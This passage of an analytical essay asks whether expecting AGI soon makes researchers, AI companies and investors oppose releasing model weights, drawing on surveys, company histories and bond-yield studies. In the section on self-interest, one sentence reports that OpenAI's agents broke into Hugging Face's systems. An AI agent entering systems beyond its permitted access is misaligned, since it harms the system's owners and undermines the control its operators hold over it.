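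Respondents may also have interpreted the questions differently. O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately left "AGI" and "open-source" undefined because both terms are contested. One person who agreed that advanced models should be open-source may have been thinking of downloadable weights, and another of published training data and code. The 2019 survey did define human-level AI, but researchers asked some people for the year by which it would have a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. The first group's timelines were about 43% shorter, and an earlier survey had found an effect in the same direction. Unless analysts allow for this, some people will appear to have short timelines only because of the version of the question they received.

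### Views on danger could explain both answers

Someone who thinks advanced AI is very dangerous will probably be warier of releasing model weights. They may also have read more about AGI and come to expect it sooner. If so, people with short timelines would oppose release more often even if their timelines had no effect on their views about release.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives some reason to suspect that researchers' timelines predict their views on release. He surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those he emailed. He asked when they thought humanity should build AGI, with options ranging from never to as fast as possible, but not when they expected it. He defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at STEM research. His questions, as the paper describes them, didn't cover open weights.

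When people wanted AGI was strongly related to their views on its danger. Those who wanted it soon tended to agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", averaging 3.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.8 for those who never wanted it. But wanting AGI soon is different from expecting it soon, and many people who dread AGI think it is close.

Field asked about expected dates only indirectly, through the statement that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", and 42% agreed. The statement combines a forecast with a judgement about priorities, so someone who expects AGI in 2050 and worries about it now would have to disagree. Agreement was highly correlated with other beliefs about AI. It averaged 1.9 among safety researchers, 3.2 among academics and 2.9 among people in industry. These averages are rough, because there were only about ten safety researchers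 and people who care about AI risk may have been more willing to answer. But they suggest that beliefs about dates, danger and control often go together.

The following invented example shows how a package like that could create a misleading link. Suppose that 100 academics mostly have long timelines and favour release, while 100 safety researchers mostly have short timelines and oppose it. Within each profession, timelines make no difference:

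| Respondents | Long timelines: favour release | Short timelines: favour release |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Safety researchers | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Everyone | 68 of 100 (68%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |

In the bottom row, people with long timelines are more than twice as likely to favour release. This difference comes entirely from their professions, so convincing an academic that AGI was near would not change the academic's view on release. The professions might in turn differ on release because they differ in their views on danger.

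In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found that respondents who were more familiar with AI safety, or wanted it to have higher priority, were more likely to support an ethical discussion before publication. Neither measure predicted how openly respondents thought researchers should share their work, which is slight evidence that concern about safety doesn't determine all their views on publication. However, we can infer little from this about their views on releasing weights. The openness score was an average of whichever three items a respondent happened to see, and more than half would not have seen the one about trained models. A person can also worry about AI and still want researchers to publish their methods.

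### A survey that would separate timelines from danger

A better survey would define AGI precisely and ask for the probability that it arrives by several dates, which could be 2028, 2035 and 2050, rather than for a single year. It would also ask about releasing particular models. For example, it could ask whether a company should publish the weights of a model that matches today's best open model, a model that speeds up AI research by half, and AGI itself. It should also ask whether respondents would change their answers if a rival had already published something similar.

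The researchers would then ask respondents separately how much harm each release would cause, how quickly AI would improve after AGI, and how much they trusted companies with withheld models. With the answers, the researchers could fill in the missing table and check whether timelines still predicted views on release among people who gave similar answers on danger.

Adjusting people's answers cannot fully isolate how timelines affect their views on release. A short timeline can make someone expect more harm from a release, because society has less time to prepare. Comparing only people who expect the same harm would hide that part of the effect. But if the comparison ignored expected harm, it would include differences that accompany short timelines without being caused by them.

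An experiment could test whether timelines themselves affect views on release by telling respondents which timeline to assume. Researchers would randomly assign half of the respondents to suppose that AGI will arrive in 2028 and the other half to suppose 2050. All of them would then consider whether to release the same model. Within each half, a random third would get no estimate of the danger, another third would read that independent testers put the added chance of an attack killing a million people at 0.01%, and the rest would read that the testers put it at 1%. Because both assignments are random, the six groups should be similar in profession and prior beliefs.

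The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Information about danger | Favour release if AGI arrives in 2028 | Favour release if AGI arrives in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| No estimate | 35% | 55% |
| 0.01% added chance | 60% | 61% |
| 1% added chance | 20% | 21% |

In this case the date would matter a great deal when people had to guess the danger but hardly at all once they knew it. This would suggest that timelines influence views on release mainly by changing how much harm people expect. If the gap stayed near 20 points in all three rows, people would have to care about the date for some other reason, such as a fear that a few companies would soon own AGI.

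Respondents might not accept the supposition that AGI will arrive in 2028. Someone who is sure that AGI is decades away may find that date too absurd to reason about, and someone who does assume it may also assume a fast takeoff. The questionnaire should therefore state the takeoff speed or vary it too. Trying to persuade respondents to change their timelines would probably work less well. Field gave each of his respondents one of four articles at random, including a vivid account of AGI arriving soon, and their opinions barely changed.

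The experiment would need about 390 people in each of six groups, or roughly 2,350 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference when support is near 50%. That number is realistic, since O'Donovan and colleagues analysed nearly twice as many responses, but those came from only about 4% of the people invited. Researchers could reduce the bias from such a low response rate by paying a smaller random sample to take part and by recruiting enough academics, company staff and safety researchers to analyse each group separately.

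They could also survey the same people every year. Forecasts have changed quickly in 2026, so this could show whether people who came to expect AGI sooner also became warier of release. It would control for anything that stays the same about a person, such as a long-held distrust of big companies, but not for events that change both opinions at once, as an alarming new model might.

Keeping people in such a study is difficult. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues contacted 352 respondents from a 2016 survey but could match usable forecasts for only 49. As a group, those 49 had moved their even-odds date from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant with so few people.

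## Do developers' release decisions follow their stated timelines?

A company that publishes a model's weights gives away something it could have sold, whereas answering a survey requires no such sacrifice. OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Anthropic have all talked publicly about how soon AGI or something like it might arrive, and all have had to decide whether to release their models' weights. If short timelines make companies withhold weights, each should have become less willing to release them as it came to expect AGI sooner.

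### OpenAI from GPT-2 to Astra

OpenAI has the longest record. The table lists its statements about AGI alongside its releases. The statements come from its 2018 charter, its 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman's January 2025 post *Reflections* and, for the company's 2026 claim about GPT-6 Astra, International Business Times' report *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model*.

| Date | What OpenAI said about AGI | What it did with its weights |
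|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | The timeline is uncertain | Withheld the full GPT-2 in February 2019, published it in November |
| February 2023 | AGI could come soon or far in the future | Launched GPT-4 the next month, weights private |
| January 2025 | Altman is confident that OpenAI knows how to build it | Promised an open-weight model in the spring, published gpt-oss in August |
| September 2026 | Astra marks the start of the "AGI era" | Kept Astra's weights private |

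In 2025, OpenAI published its first open-weight language model in over five years, shortly after Altman had expressed more confidence about AGI than ever. This contradicts the usual assumption that developers who expect AGI soon will withhold their models' weights.

OpenAI's explanations of its releases rarely mention AGI timelines. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the full GPT-2 because people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. It cited its charter's prediction that safety concerns would reduce its publishing, but called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. In May it published a larger version than the one it first released, partly because many others could already train something as good.

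In November, OpenAI published the weights of the full GPT-2 model. People had given its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, so releasing it seemed to add little risk. One research partner had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of anyone misusing it.

The prospect of AGI influenced OpenAI's release procedure. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that researchers would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes work if they succeeded in building AGI, and that OpenAI was creating one. Such practice would be useful whether AGI is five or fifty years away.

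OpenAI (2020) ended this period of openness by offering GPT-3 only through an API, which let customers' software use the model on hosted servers. OpenAI said that the revenue would pay for its research, that few organisations could run such large models anyway, and that it could respond to misuse by cutting off access. It did not mention AGI being closer.

Risk alone can't explain why OpenAI kept its flagship models closed after that. In a March 2024 submission to the NTIA, OpenAI (2024) wrote that even its most capable models were not rated as especially risky. It did give one safety reason for hosting them: it had recently caught state-backed hackers using GPT-4. It also wrote that scholars disagreed about how soon catastrophic risks would arise, and that it could neither rule them out nor be certain they were imminent. Its policy was to test each model and decide based on the measured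 risk.

An email to OpenAI's board suggests a different motive for openness, which is keeping rivals out of the market. In October 2022, Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, and doing so soon, before the rival company Stability or someone else did. He wrote that this would help discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email became public in Musk's lawsuit, and Willison (2026) reposted it. OpenAI released no such model at the time, so the email shows only what Altman was considering.

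DeepSeek published R1 on January 20, 2025. Less than two weeks later, someone asked Altman in a public question session on Reddit whether OpenAI would release model weights. He replied that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history", but added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed with him and that a new open-source strategy wasn't the company's highest priority (quoted in Willison, 2025).

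That spring OpenAI promised an open model. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said the company made the decision because customers wanted to run models on their own machines, fine-tune them and keep control of their data (quoted in Willison, 2025). After a delay for safety tests, OpenAI released gpt-oss on August 5.

The two gpt-oss models that OpenAI released were well short of its best work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger one nearly matched o4-mini, a small hosted model that OpenAI had launched that April. Even after OpenAI fine-tuned it for malicious use to test its risks, it did not reach the level of danger OpenAI calls "High". Two days after the release, OpenAI launched GPT-5, its new flagship, and kept the weights private. Goldman (2025) noted in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that the company was still keeping its most valuable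 intellectual property to itself.

The release of gpt-oss shows that a company expecting AGI soon may still publish some model weights, but it isn't evidence that the company would publish anything close to AGI. It fits the position Zvi thinks is consistent, which is to support open weights up to some level of capability.

In September 2026 OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for hacking, a level above High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explained that the model could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and that this required stronger safeguards. Later that month Altman announced that OpenAI had met its goal of building an AI research intern (Constantin, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*, 2026). OpenAI released its next flagships, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, on November 17 through ChatGPT, the coding product Codex and the API (the-geek.ru,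 *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol*, 2026). It had been just as closed with its flagships since 2020, when it made no claims that AGI was near, so the 2026 releases don't show that the approach of AGI made it secretive.

### Meta's change of tone

Meta comes closest to the expected pattern. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* alongside the weights of Llama 3.1. He gave no date for AGI. He argued that openness would spread AI's benefits and power more widely, and that large institutions with plenty of computing power could keep smaller bad actors in check. He also said that giving the models away cost Meta little revenue because it didn't sell access to them, and that Meta wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, as it had depended on Apple's phones.

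A year later, in his July 30, 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was now in sight and that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves. He added that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026.

Zuckerberg's shorter timeline may not explain Meta's later closed model, because he gave investors another reason on the day he published the letter. He said that some models were getting too big for most outsiders to use, so sharing them might mainly help competitors. He mentioned safety as a separate concern and denied that Meta's thinking had changed much. In April 2024, he had already told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop releasing models if their abilities changed in a way that made release irresponsible.

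Meta had also changed its leadership. LeCun left the company, and Wang took charge of its AI work in mid-2025, months after co-writing *Superintelligence Strategy*. The two men disagree about both timelines and danger, so we couldn't tell from the change in leadership which belief mattered.

In August 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer. If Meta's belief that superintelligence was near had been reason enough to keep Muse Spark closed, Meta should have kept the later model closed too, unless it considered Glimmer less dangerous or less valuable. In either case, its decision would have depended on the model as well as the timeline.

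### Liang Wenfeng's case for giving models away

DeepSeek may be the best example of a company that expects AGI fairly soon and publishes its models anyway. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business publication 36Kr, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that AGI might take two, five or ten years but would arrive within our lifetimes, and that DeepSeek would not become closed-source.

Liang's range of two to ten years isn't quite a short timeline, and his views may have changed since 2024. But he clearly thought AGI was close enough to affect DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023 and existed to pursue it.

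Liang argued that secrecy gives a company only a temporary advantage when technology is changing so fast, and that OpenAI's closed models would not stop others from catching up. He thought the lasting advantage was a team's accumulated knowledge and habit of innovating, and that such a team loses little by publishing. He also said openness attracts talent, because engineers are proud when others build on their work, and he described it as more a matter of culture than of business. He didn't base his defense of openness on AGI being far away or harmless.

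If Liang is right that leads don't last, a short timeline gives a company little reason to keep its weights secret. A rival laboratory that expects to reach AGI first and then stay ahead would conclude from the same timeline that it should keep its weights secret. But Liang's argument is only about DeepSeek's competitive position, not about whether criminals should have the weights.

The Chinese government might have had its own reasons for wanting open models. Artzi, a computer scientist at Cornell, thinks China probably uses subsidies and other industrial policy to encourage its open-model laboratories, though he stresses that outsiders can't tell how independent they are. State pressure is unlikely to explain why DeepSeek began publishing weights, since it was already doing so in November 2023, before it was famous. It could help explain why DeepSeek continued after R1 made it a national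 success.

### The July 2026 letter

The companies that signed the open letter of July 2026 had very different release policies. The letter (Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026) never mentions AGI. Its signatories want the US government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They admit that a release is hard to reverse, but argue that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers, and that relying on a few closed systems creates its own points of failure.

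They also defend distillation as an ordinary way to improve models, and want targeted laws against unlawful copying instead of broad restrictions. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* points out that OpenAI had itself accused DeepSeek of violating its terms by distilling OpenAI's models.

Nvidia and Microsoft led the campaign, and Meta, Amazon, Google, SpaceX, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face signed the letter. Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories by August 3. OpenAI joined after the first version had circulated, with little publicity, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. Days earlier, OpenAI's Dean Ball had argued that open-weight models discourage investment in AI. Anthropic was the most prominent American developer not to sign. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai did not sign either, which is unsurprising because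 the letter is about American leadership.

The letter did not commit its signatories to publishing anything. It describes organisations reserving the most capable systems for the hardest problems and running cheaper, specialised models for everything else, which a company that sells access to a closed flagship model can endorse. OpenAI's signature is therefore weak evidence about what it would do with AGI, though it shows that a company which expected AGI soon was willing to oppose restrictions on open weights in general.

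Four days after the letter's date, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published another, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. According to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), the signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Within a week, OpenAI opposed new restrictions on open weights and its chief scientist asked for ways to slow frontier AI research. Someone could consistently support both if they saw automated research inside the largest laboratories as the urgent danger and today's open models as a lesser one.

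### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic has forecast an early arrival more plainly than the other three. In October 2024 Amodei wrote that "powerful AI", his preferred term for something like AGI, could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In March 2025 the company told the White House that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. It has never published the weights of a Claude model, which fits the usual assumption. But its policy was the same in early 2023, before it made either forecast.

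Amodei gives no date for AGI in his July 2026 statement explaining his absence from the letter. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will overtake the United States in AI, and he thinks that whether that government publishes its weights is irrelevant to the danger. His second concern is that people will misuse powerful models, or that the models will be badly aligned. He accepts that open weights are potentially riskier in these respects, but argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to help, because dangerous users are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

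Amodei asks instead for tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would check for hacking ability, biological dangers and alignment problems before release. Weaker models built by start-ups and universities would be exempt. He thinks the tests would have to be global to work, and that China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

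Hindustan Times objects that these measures favour companies that already own a lot of computing power. Chip controls and action on distillation would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But mandatory testing would burden Anthropic too, and a ban on Chinese models would have protected its sales more directly than anything on his list. His opposition to a ban is some evidence that he isn't only protecting revenue, although it also spared him a fight with most of his industry.

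His statement only partly explains Anthropic's practice. Anthropic calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". The first Claude models, from 2023, are far weaker than models anyone can now download, so publishing their weights would add almost no danger, but Anthropic hasn't done so. It may worry about revealing how it trains its models, or think publishing isn't worth the effort, but neither reason depends on when AGI will arrive.

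Anthropic also differs from OpenAI more in what it says about danger than in when it expects powerful AI. In the first half of 2026, five of every 1,000 words that Anthropic and Amodei published concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman, according to a Financial Times analysis reported in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). Word counts are a crude measure, but both companies expected powerful AI soon, and only OpenAI, which wrote far less about the risks, signed the letter.

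### Who can afford to be open?

Artzi thinks self-interest has taken over the debate on all sides. Open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, while Hugging Face makes its money as a platform for sharing models. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, Hugging Face offered to settle if OpenAI paid $100 million, which looked to Artzi like a gift to the platform. He includes himself, since academics like him need open models for research. He also discloses that he works for Google DeepMind and deliberately leaves Google out of his account.

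He doesn't dismiss an argument because it suits the person making it. Regulation is probably easier with a few large, stable companies, and it helps to have someone liable when a model hacks into a system. His most useful point is that volunteers can write open-source software by giving their time, but training a large model also takes expensive chips and electricity, which someone has to pay for. Meta could pay with advertising revenue, and DeepSeek began with money from Liang's hedge fund. A company that depends on selling access to its models can't give away its best one without another source of income, no matter how far off it thinks AGI is.

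Meta's advertising business helps explain why it released Llama's weights. Meta was still an advertising company in April 2026, when it withheld the weights of Muse Spark, so something else must have changed. Nvidia's interest in selling chips is more stable, so its support for openness is very weak evidence of what it thinks about AGI.

Mladenovic and colleagues' model predicts that companies behind the leader will publish more. That fits DeepSeek and partly fits OpenAI in 2025, which was near the front overall but had no recent open language model, while Chinese developers had several. heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* described competition with China as the apparent motive for gpt-oss. Meta fits less well, since it wasn't leading the field when it withheld Muse Spark's weights.

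A shortage of computing power can also make releasing weights attractive, because people who download a model run it on their own hardware. This probably matters most for Chinese laboratories. Liang told 36Kr that his problem was the American embargo on advanced chips, never money, and Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers after launching Kimi K3. A shortage does not explain gpt-oss well, because the smaller version runs in 16 gigabytes of memory and so relieves OpenAI's servers only of fairly light work.

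Recruitment is the best-documented motive for openness. Sutskever mentioned it in his 2016 email, OpenAI listed it in 2024 among the reasons companies publish weights, and Liang gave it as a reason for staying open. But companies always want good engineers, so recruitment can't explain why OpenAI stopped publishing in 2020 and started again in 2025.

The American government encouraged open models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released gpt-oss, and OpenAI spoke of helping to spread "democratic AI" when it announced the model. But by then OpenAI had been promising the model for almost four months. The government more clearly influenced the 2026 letter, which companies signed because they had heard that officials might restrict open weights.

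Commercial interest and timelines can also be hard to separate. Artzi doubts that apps and servers alone could justify the laboratories' valuations, unless AI starts improving itself very soon. A company that expects such self-improvement has a strong commercial reason to keep its best weights private, since they might lead to an enormous advantage. It would also have a safety reason, and an outsider who sees only a closed model can't tell which reason led to the decision.

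### Four changes of policy

Setting aside GPT-2's nine-month delay, these four companies have clearly changed their release policies four times. OpenAI moved towards closed models in 2020, then released an open one in 2025. Meta kept Muse Spark closed, then opened Muse Glimmer. DeepSeek and Anthropic have kept their original policies. Over these years the leading companies mostly spoke of AGI as getting closer, but a steadily shortening timeline can't by itself explain two changes towards secrecy and two towards openness.

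Four changes are too few to establish much more. If each had been equally likely to go either way, all four would have been towards secrecy one time in 16 by chance. Even that result would have been ambiguous, because models also became more dangerous, more expensive to train and more profitable over the same period.

Comparing the companies with one another doesn't help much either, since none of them has said that AGI is decades away. A useful comparison would include a developer that expects AGI in 2060 and has a flagship model valuable enough to withhold. Public statements are also an uncertain guide to what executives believe, because a company can attract staff by announcing that AGI is near and reassure regulators by talking about safety. Private documents have been more revealing. Sutskever's email and Altman's proposal to the board both mention a competitive benefit of openness,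 and both became public only because Musk sued OpenAI.

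## How do investors connect AGI and open weights?

Unlike most survey respondents, investors bet money on what they expect. Well-known venture capitalists have argued in public about whether companies should release model weights, but have rarely said when they expect AGI. Bond prices may reflect beliefs about AGI, but they combine the trades of many people, most of whom have never said anything about open weights.

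### Khosla, Andreessen and Horowitz

In March 2024, days after Musk sued OpenAI, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla defended the company on X, calling the lawsuits a distraction from "getting to AGI and its benefits". Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, accused Khosla of lobbying to ban open source. *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024) describes what followed.

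Khosla replied, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" He thought AI mattered even more to national security than the atomic bomb had, because the United States was in an economic war with China that it had to win. But he didn't want anyone to slow down development of the most advanced AI, since he considered hostile countries a far bigger danger.

Andreessen first took the comparison with the Manhattan Project literally. He contrasted the project's staff vetting, constant surveillance and armed guards with security at OpenAI, which he likened to Swiss cheese. He said, without offering evidence, that he assumed China was already downloading American AI research every night. He then called the comparison absurd, saying that AI is mathematics and not a weapon, and that companies of any size and independent developers should be free to work on it. He has long argued that openness stops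 a few technology firms and government agencies from controlling the most advanced research.

Neither Khosla nor Andreessen gave a date for AGI in this exchange. Khosla treated it as a prize worth racing for, but a race can last five years or thirty. Andreessen dismissed fears about AI as a moral panic, which is a view about danger that he could hold even if he expected AGI next year. Inferring from their views on openness that Khosla had the short timeline and Andreessen the long one would assume that timelines and openness are linked, which is the question here.

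They did agree about theft. Khosla accepted that the leading companies needed better security and wanted the government to help provide it. His case for secrecy depends on better security, because keeping weights from the public does little to stop China if Chinese spies can copy them.

Both men had money at stake. In 2019, Khosla's firm invested $50 million in OpenAI, which sells access to closed models. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, many of which would presumably benefit from free models to build on.

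Andreessen's business partner, Ben Horowitz, considers open models critical for security, innovation and competition, and worries about a handful of frontier laboratories dominating the industry. He made this case in *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), a podcast episode that their firm released in July. The episode summary gives no AGI date. Horowitz says that the AI market is still in its earliest stages, but someone could believe that and still expect AGI in 2028.

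a16z's *Ben Horowitz*, the notes to an earlier talk (a16z is the firm's nickname), adds an argument about China. Horowitz thinks the Biden administration treated closed models as a new Manhattan Project while Chinese developers won over the world's programmers with DeepSeek. He calls secrecy a delusion because Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals. That is weak evidence, since employing foreigners doesn't show that any of them leaked anything. His other point is that weights carry values, so a world that runs on Chinese models may get Chinese answers about Tiananmen Square or free speech. If he is right, the United States has a reason to publish good models whether AGI is near or far.

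### Why expecting AGI should raise interest rates

The Japan Times' *What the markets really think about AI* (2025) argues for looking at prices, which combine the views of many sophisticated investors with "skin in the game".

A US Treasury bond is a loan to the American government. Its yield is the yearly return a buyer gets by holding it until the government repays the loan. The payments are fixed, so the yield falls when buyers bid up the price. A real yield is the yield after inflation.

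*AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that people who expect AGI soon should want to save less. If they think it will make everyone much richer by 2040, they can expect an extra thousand dollars to matter less to them then than it does today, so they have a reason to spend now and even to borrow. If they instead think AI will kill everyone by 2040, they have no reason to save for 2050. In both cases people are less willing to lend, so borrowers have to offer a higher real interest rate.

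A simple version of the standard formula is:

real interest rate ≈ ρ + γg + δ

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth in consumption they expect each year, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. The last term, δ, is the yearly chance that money stops mattering, because of either extinction or unlimited abundance. If ρ is 1%, γ is 2, expected growth is 1% and δ is zero, the rate is 3%. If AGI raises expected growth to 5%, the rate becomes 11%. If growth stays at 1% but people see a 5% chance of extinction each year, it becomes 8%. (The formula leaves out uncertainty, which makes people save more as a precaution and lowers the rate.)

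When Chow and colleagues wrote, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come. Three years later, in March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations hadn't shown up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

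The argument about extinction depends on people acting on a belief that most would find hard to live by. Someone who sees a serious chance of extinction might still save as usual, reasoning that the money will matter only if they survive.

Another weakness of the argument about abundance is that the gains may not go to everyone. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built models that give opposite answers about interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that whoever is rich when the technology arrives will control more of the automated labour, and finds that interest rates rise substantially beforehand. His 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), allows for households that own different assets. In that model, growth jumps from 2% to 11% a year while the interest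 rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. This is because the gains go to people who hold risky assets such as shares, while those who hold mostly safe bonds may expect to become poorer and so want to save more. Low interest rates are therefore weaker evidence of long timelines than Chow and colleagues first suggested.

### Yields fell when companies released closed models

The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI, such as government debt and central banks. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) instead examines how yields changed around the release dates of major AI models. If investors learn something new about AI's future from a release, long-term yields should move.

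The first version of their study covered 15 release dates in 2023 and 2024, nearly all for closed models, and found that bond yields fell. (MIT Sloan's account of the study has this backwards, with bond prices falling.) According to the simplest theory, yields should have risen if investors took each new model as a sign that AGI was coming.

The falls were also suspiciously large. Together, they would mean that the releases had lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, when those yields averaged about 4.25%.

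In July 2026 Andrews and Farboodi published a revised version covering 30 releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields again fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. For the standard theory alone to explain this, investors would have had to cut their forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points after each release, or nearly 1.5 points after all 30. Andrews and Farboodi admit this seems surprisingly large. Alternatively, investors might have lowered their estimate of the yearly probability of extinction or unlimited abundance by almost three percentage points in total, which is no more plausible.

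### Björkegren's comparison of open and closed releases

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) extended the original study to open-weight models. Its sample has 47 releases from late November 2022 to August 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. The open releases include Meta's Llama models, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

He followed yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after it. He started early because news about a model often leaks. Andrews and Farboodi note, for example, that METR had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. He ended late because investors may need time to work out what the news means.

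With 47 releases in under three years, many of these windows overlap. OpenAI published gpt-oss on August 5, 2025 and launched GPT-5 two days later, so almost every day in one window is also in the other. A simple average would count the same change in yields once as an effect of an open model and again as an effect of a closed one. Björkegren used a regression to separate them. On August 12, for instance, the change in yield would be:

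normal daily trend + effect of an open release after 5 days + effect of a closed release after 3 days + everything else

He estimated the effects for each day from all the releases together. This works if the effects of separate releases simply add up. It also gives one average path for open models and one for closed ones, so it can hide large differences between, say, Llama 2 and R1.

Between 10 and 15 trading days after a closed release, yields on 30-year Treasury bonds were 13 to 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) lower than at the start of the window, after allowing for the trend. After an open release, they were 11 to 15 basis points higher. When he pooled all the releases, the two movements roughly cancelled, which makes the large total effect much less puzzling.

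The table gives his estimates for the last day of the window, in basis points:

| Type of bond | Open release | Closed release | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-year Treasury | +12.8 | −17.6 | 30.4 |
| 30-year Treasury, protected from inflation | +6.8 | −9.6 | 16.4 |
| Corporate, 15 years or more | +16.2 | −14.6 | 30.8 |

The second row matters most because the theory is about real interest rates. The difference there is only about half as large as the one for ordinary Treasury yields. Much of the movement in ordinary yields therefore seems to reflect expected inflation, which rose around open releases and fell around closed ones.

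### How solid is the result?

Yields move every day, so some pattern would appear around any 47 dates. To test whether chance could explain the results, Björkegren drew 5,000 sets of random dates and calculated the same figures for each. He also shuffled the real release dates into two arbitrary groups to see how often the gap between them was as large as the gap between open and closed releases. Chance rarely produced a gap that large, or a fall as large as the one around closed releases.

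The rise around open releases is less certain. The probability of seeing so large a change by chance was roughly 4% to 8% for ordinary 30-year bonds and 8% to 19% for inflation-protected ones. These probabilities are slightly too low, because in his placebo tests, intervals meant to be right 95% of the time were right only about 91% or 92% of the time. When he used the median change instead of the regression, most of the open-release path stayed within the range that random dates produced 90% of the time. The rise was also hard to distinguish from the trend in some tests that used only 2023 and 2024, shorter windows, or controls for other economic news.

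The timing is also hard to explain, because 12.2 of the 17.6 basis points by which yields fell around closed releases came before release day. Leaks could explain part of this, but the public often learned a model's abilities only when it came out. Another possibility is that closed releases happened to come when yields were already falling.

Other events certainly complicated the comparison. Meta released Llama 4 on April 5, 2025, three days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, and long-term yields jumped the following week. Björkegren tested whether one or two releases of each kind produced the pattern by leaving them out in turn. The pattern remained, although the difference was no longer statistically significant in some of these smaller samples.

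His data also end before the release of the open models that caused most of the arguments in 2026. He left out Moonshot and Z.ai because their releases for English-speaking users had been minor, so the study can't show how investors reacted to Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3.

### AGI forecasts don't explain the difference

If investors connected open weights with AGI timelines, open releases might have changed their expected date for AGI differently from closed ones. Björkegren couldn't observe investors' timelines, so he used forecasts from Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events. He chose the forecasts of when someone will announce the first general AI system. To count, a single system has to pass a demanding conversation test, show general skill with robots and do well on several tests of knowledge.

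The median Metaculus forecast moved in similar ways around open and closed releases, but bond yields moved in one direction around open releases and in the other around closed ones. Changes in Metaculus users' AGI timelines therefore probably don't explain why bond investors reacted differently to open releases.

He then ignored openness and divided all the releases by whether the AGI forecast had moved earlier or later. The direction of the forecast change didn't consistently explain the yields, and neither did a model's score on a popular leaderboard or its distance from the best model at the time. Among open releases, whether the developer was Chinese made no clear difference.

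This is the closest the price evidence comes to showing whether people connect AGI timelines with the release of model weights, and it suggests that they treat the two separately. But the timeline forecasts come from Metaculus volunteers, and investors may have changed their own timelines when those forecasts did not change.

In their July 2026 revision, Andrews and Farboodi divided their 30 closed releases by whether the AGI forecast on the same Metaculus question moved earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where it moved earlier. Around the other 13, the changes were small enough to be chance. Andrews and Farboodi also ranked the releases by how far the forecast had moved and by how far yields had moved. Over windows of 15 trading days on either side of a release, the two rankings were correlated, at 0.43 for 30-year bonds. Over 30 days on either side, that correlation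 shrank to 0.18 and was no longer significant.

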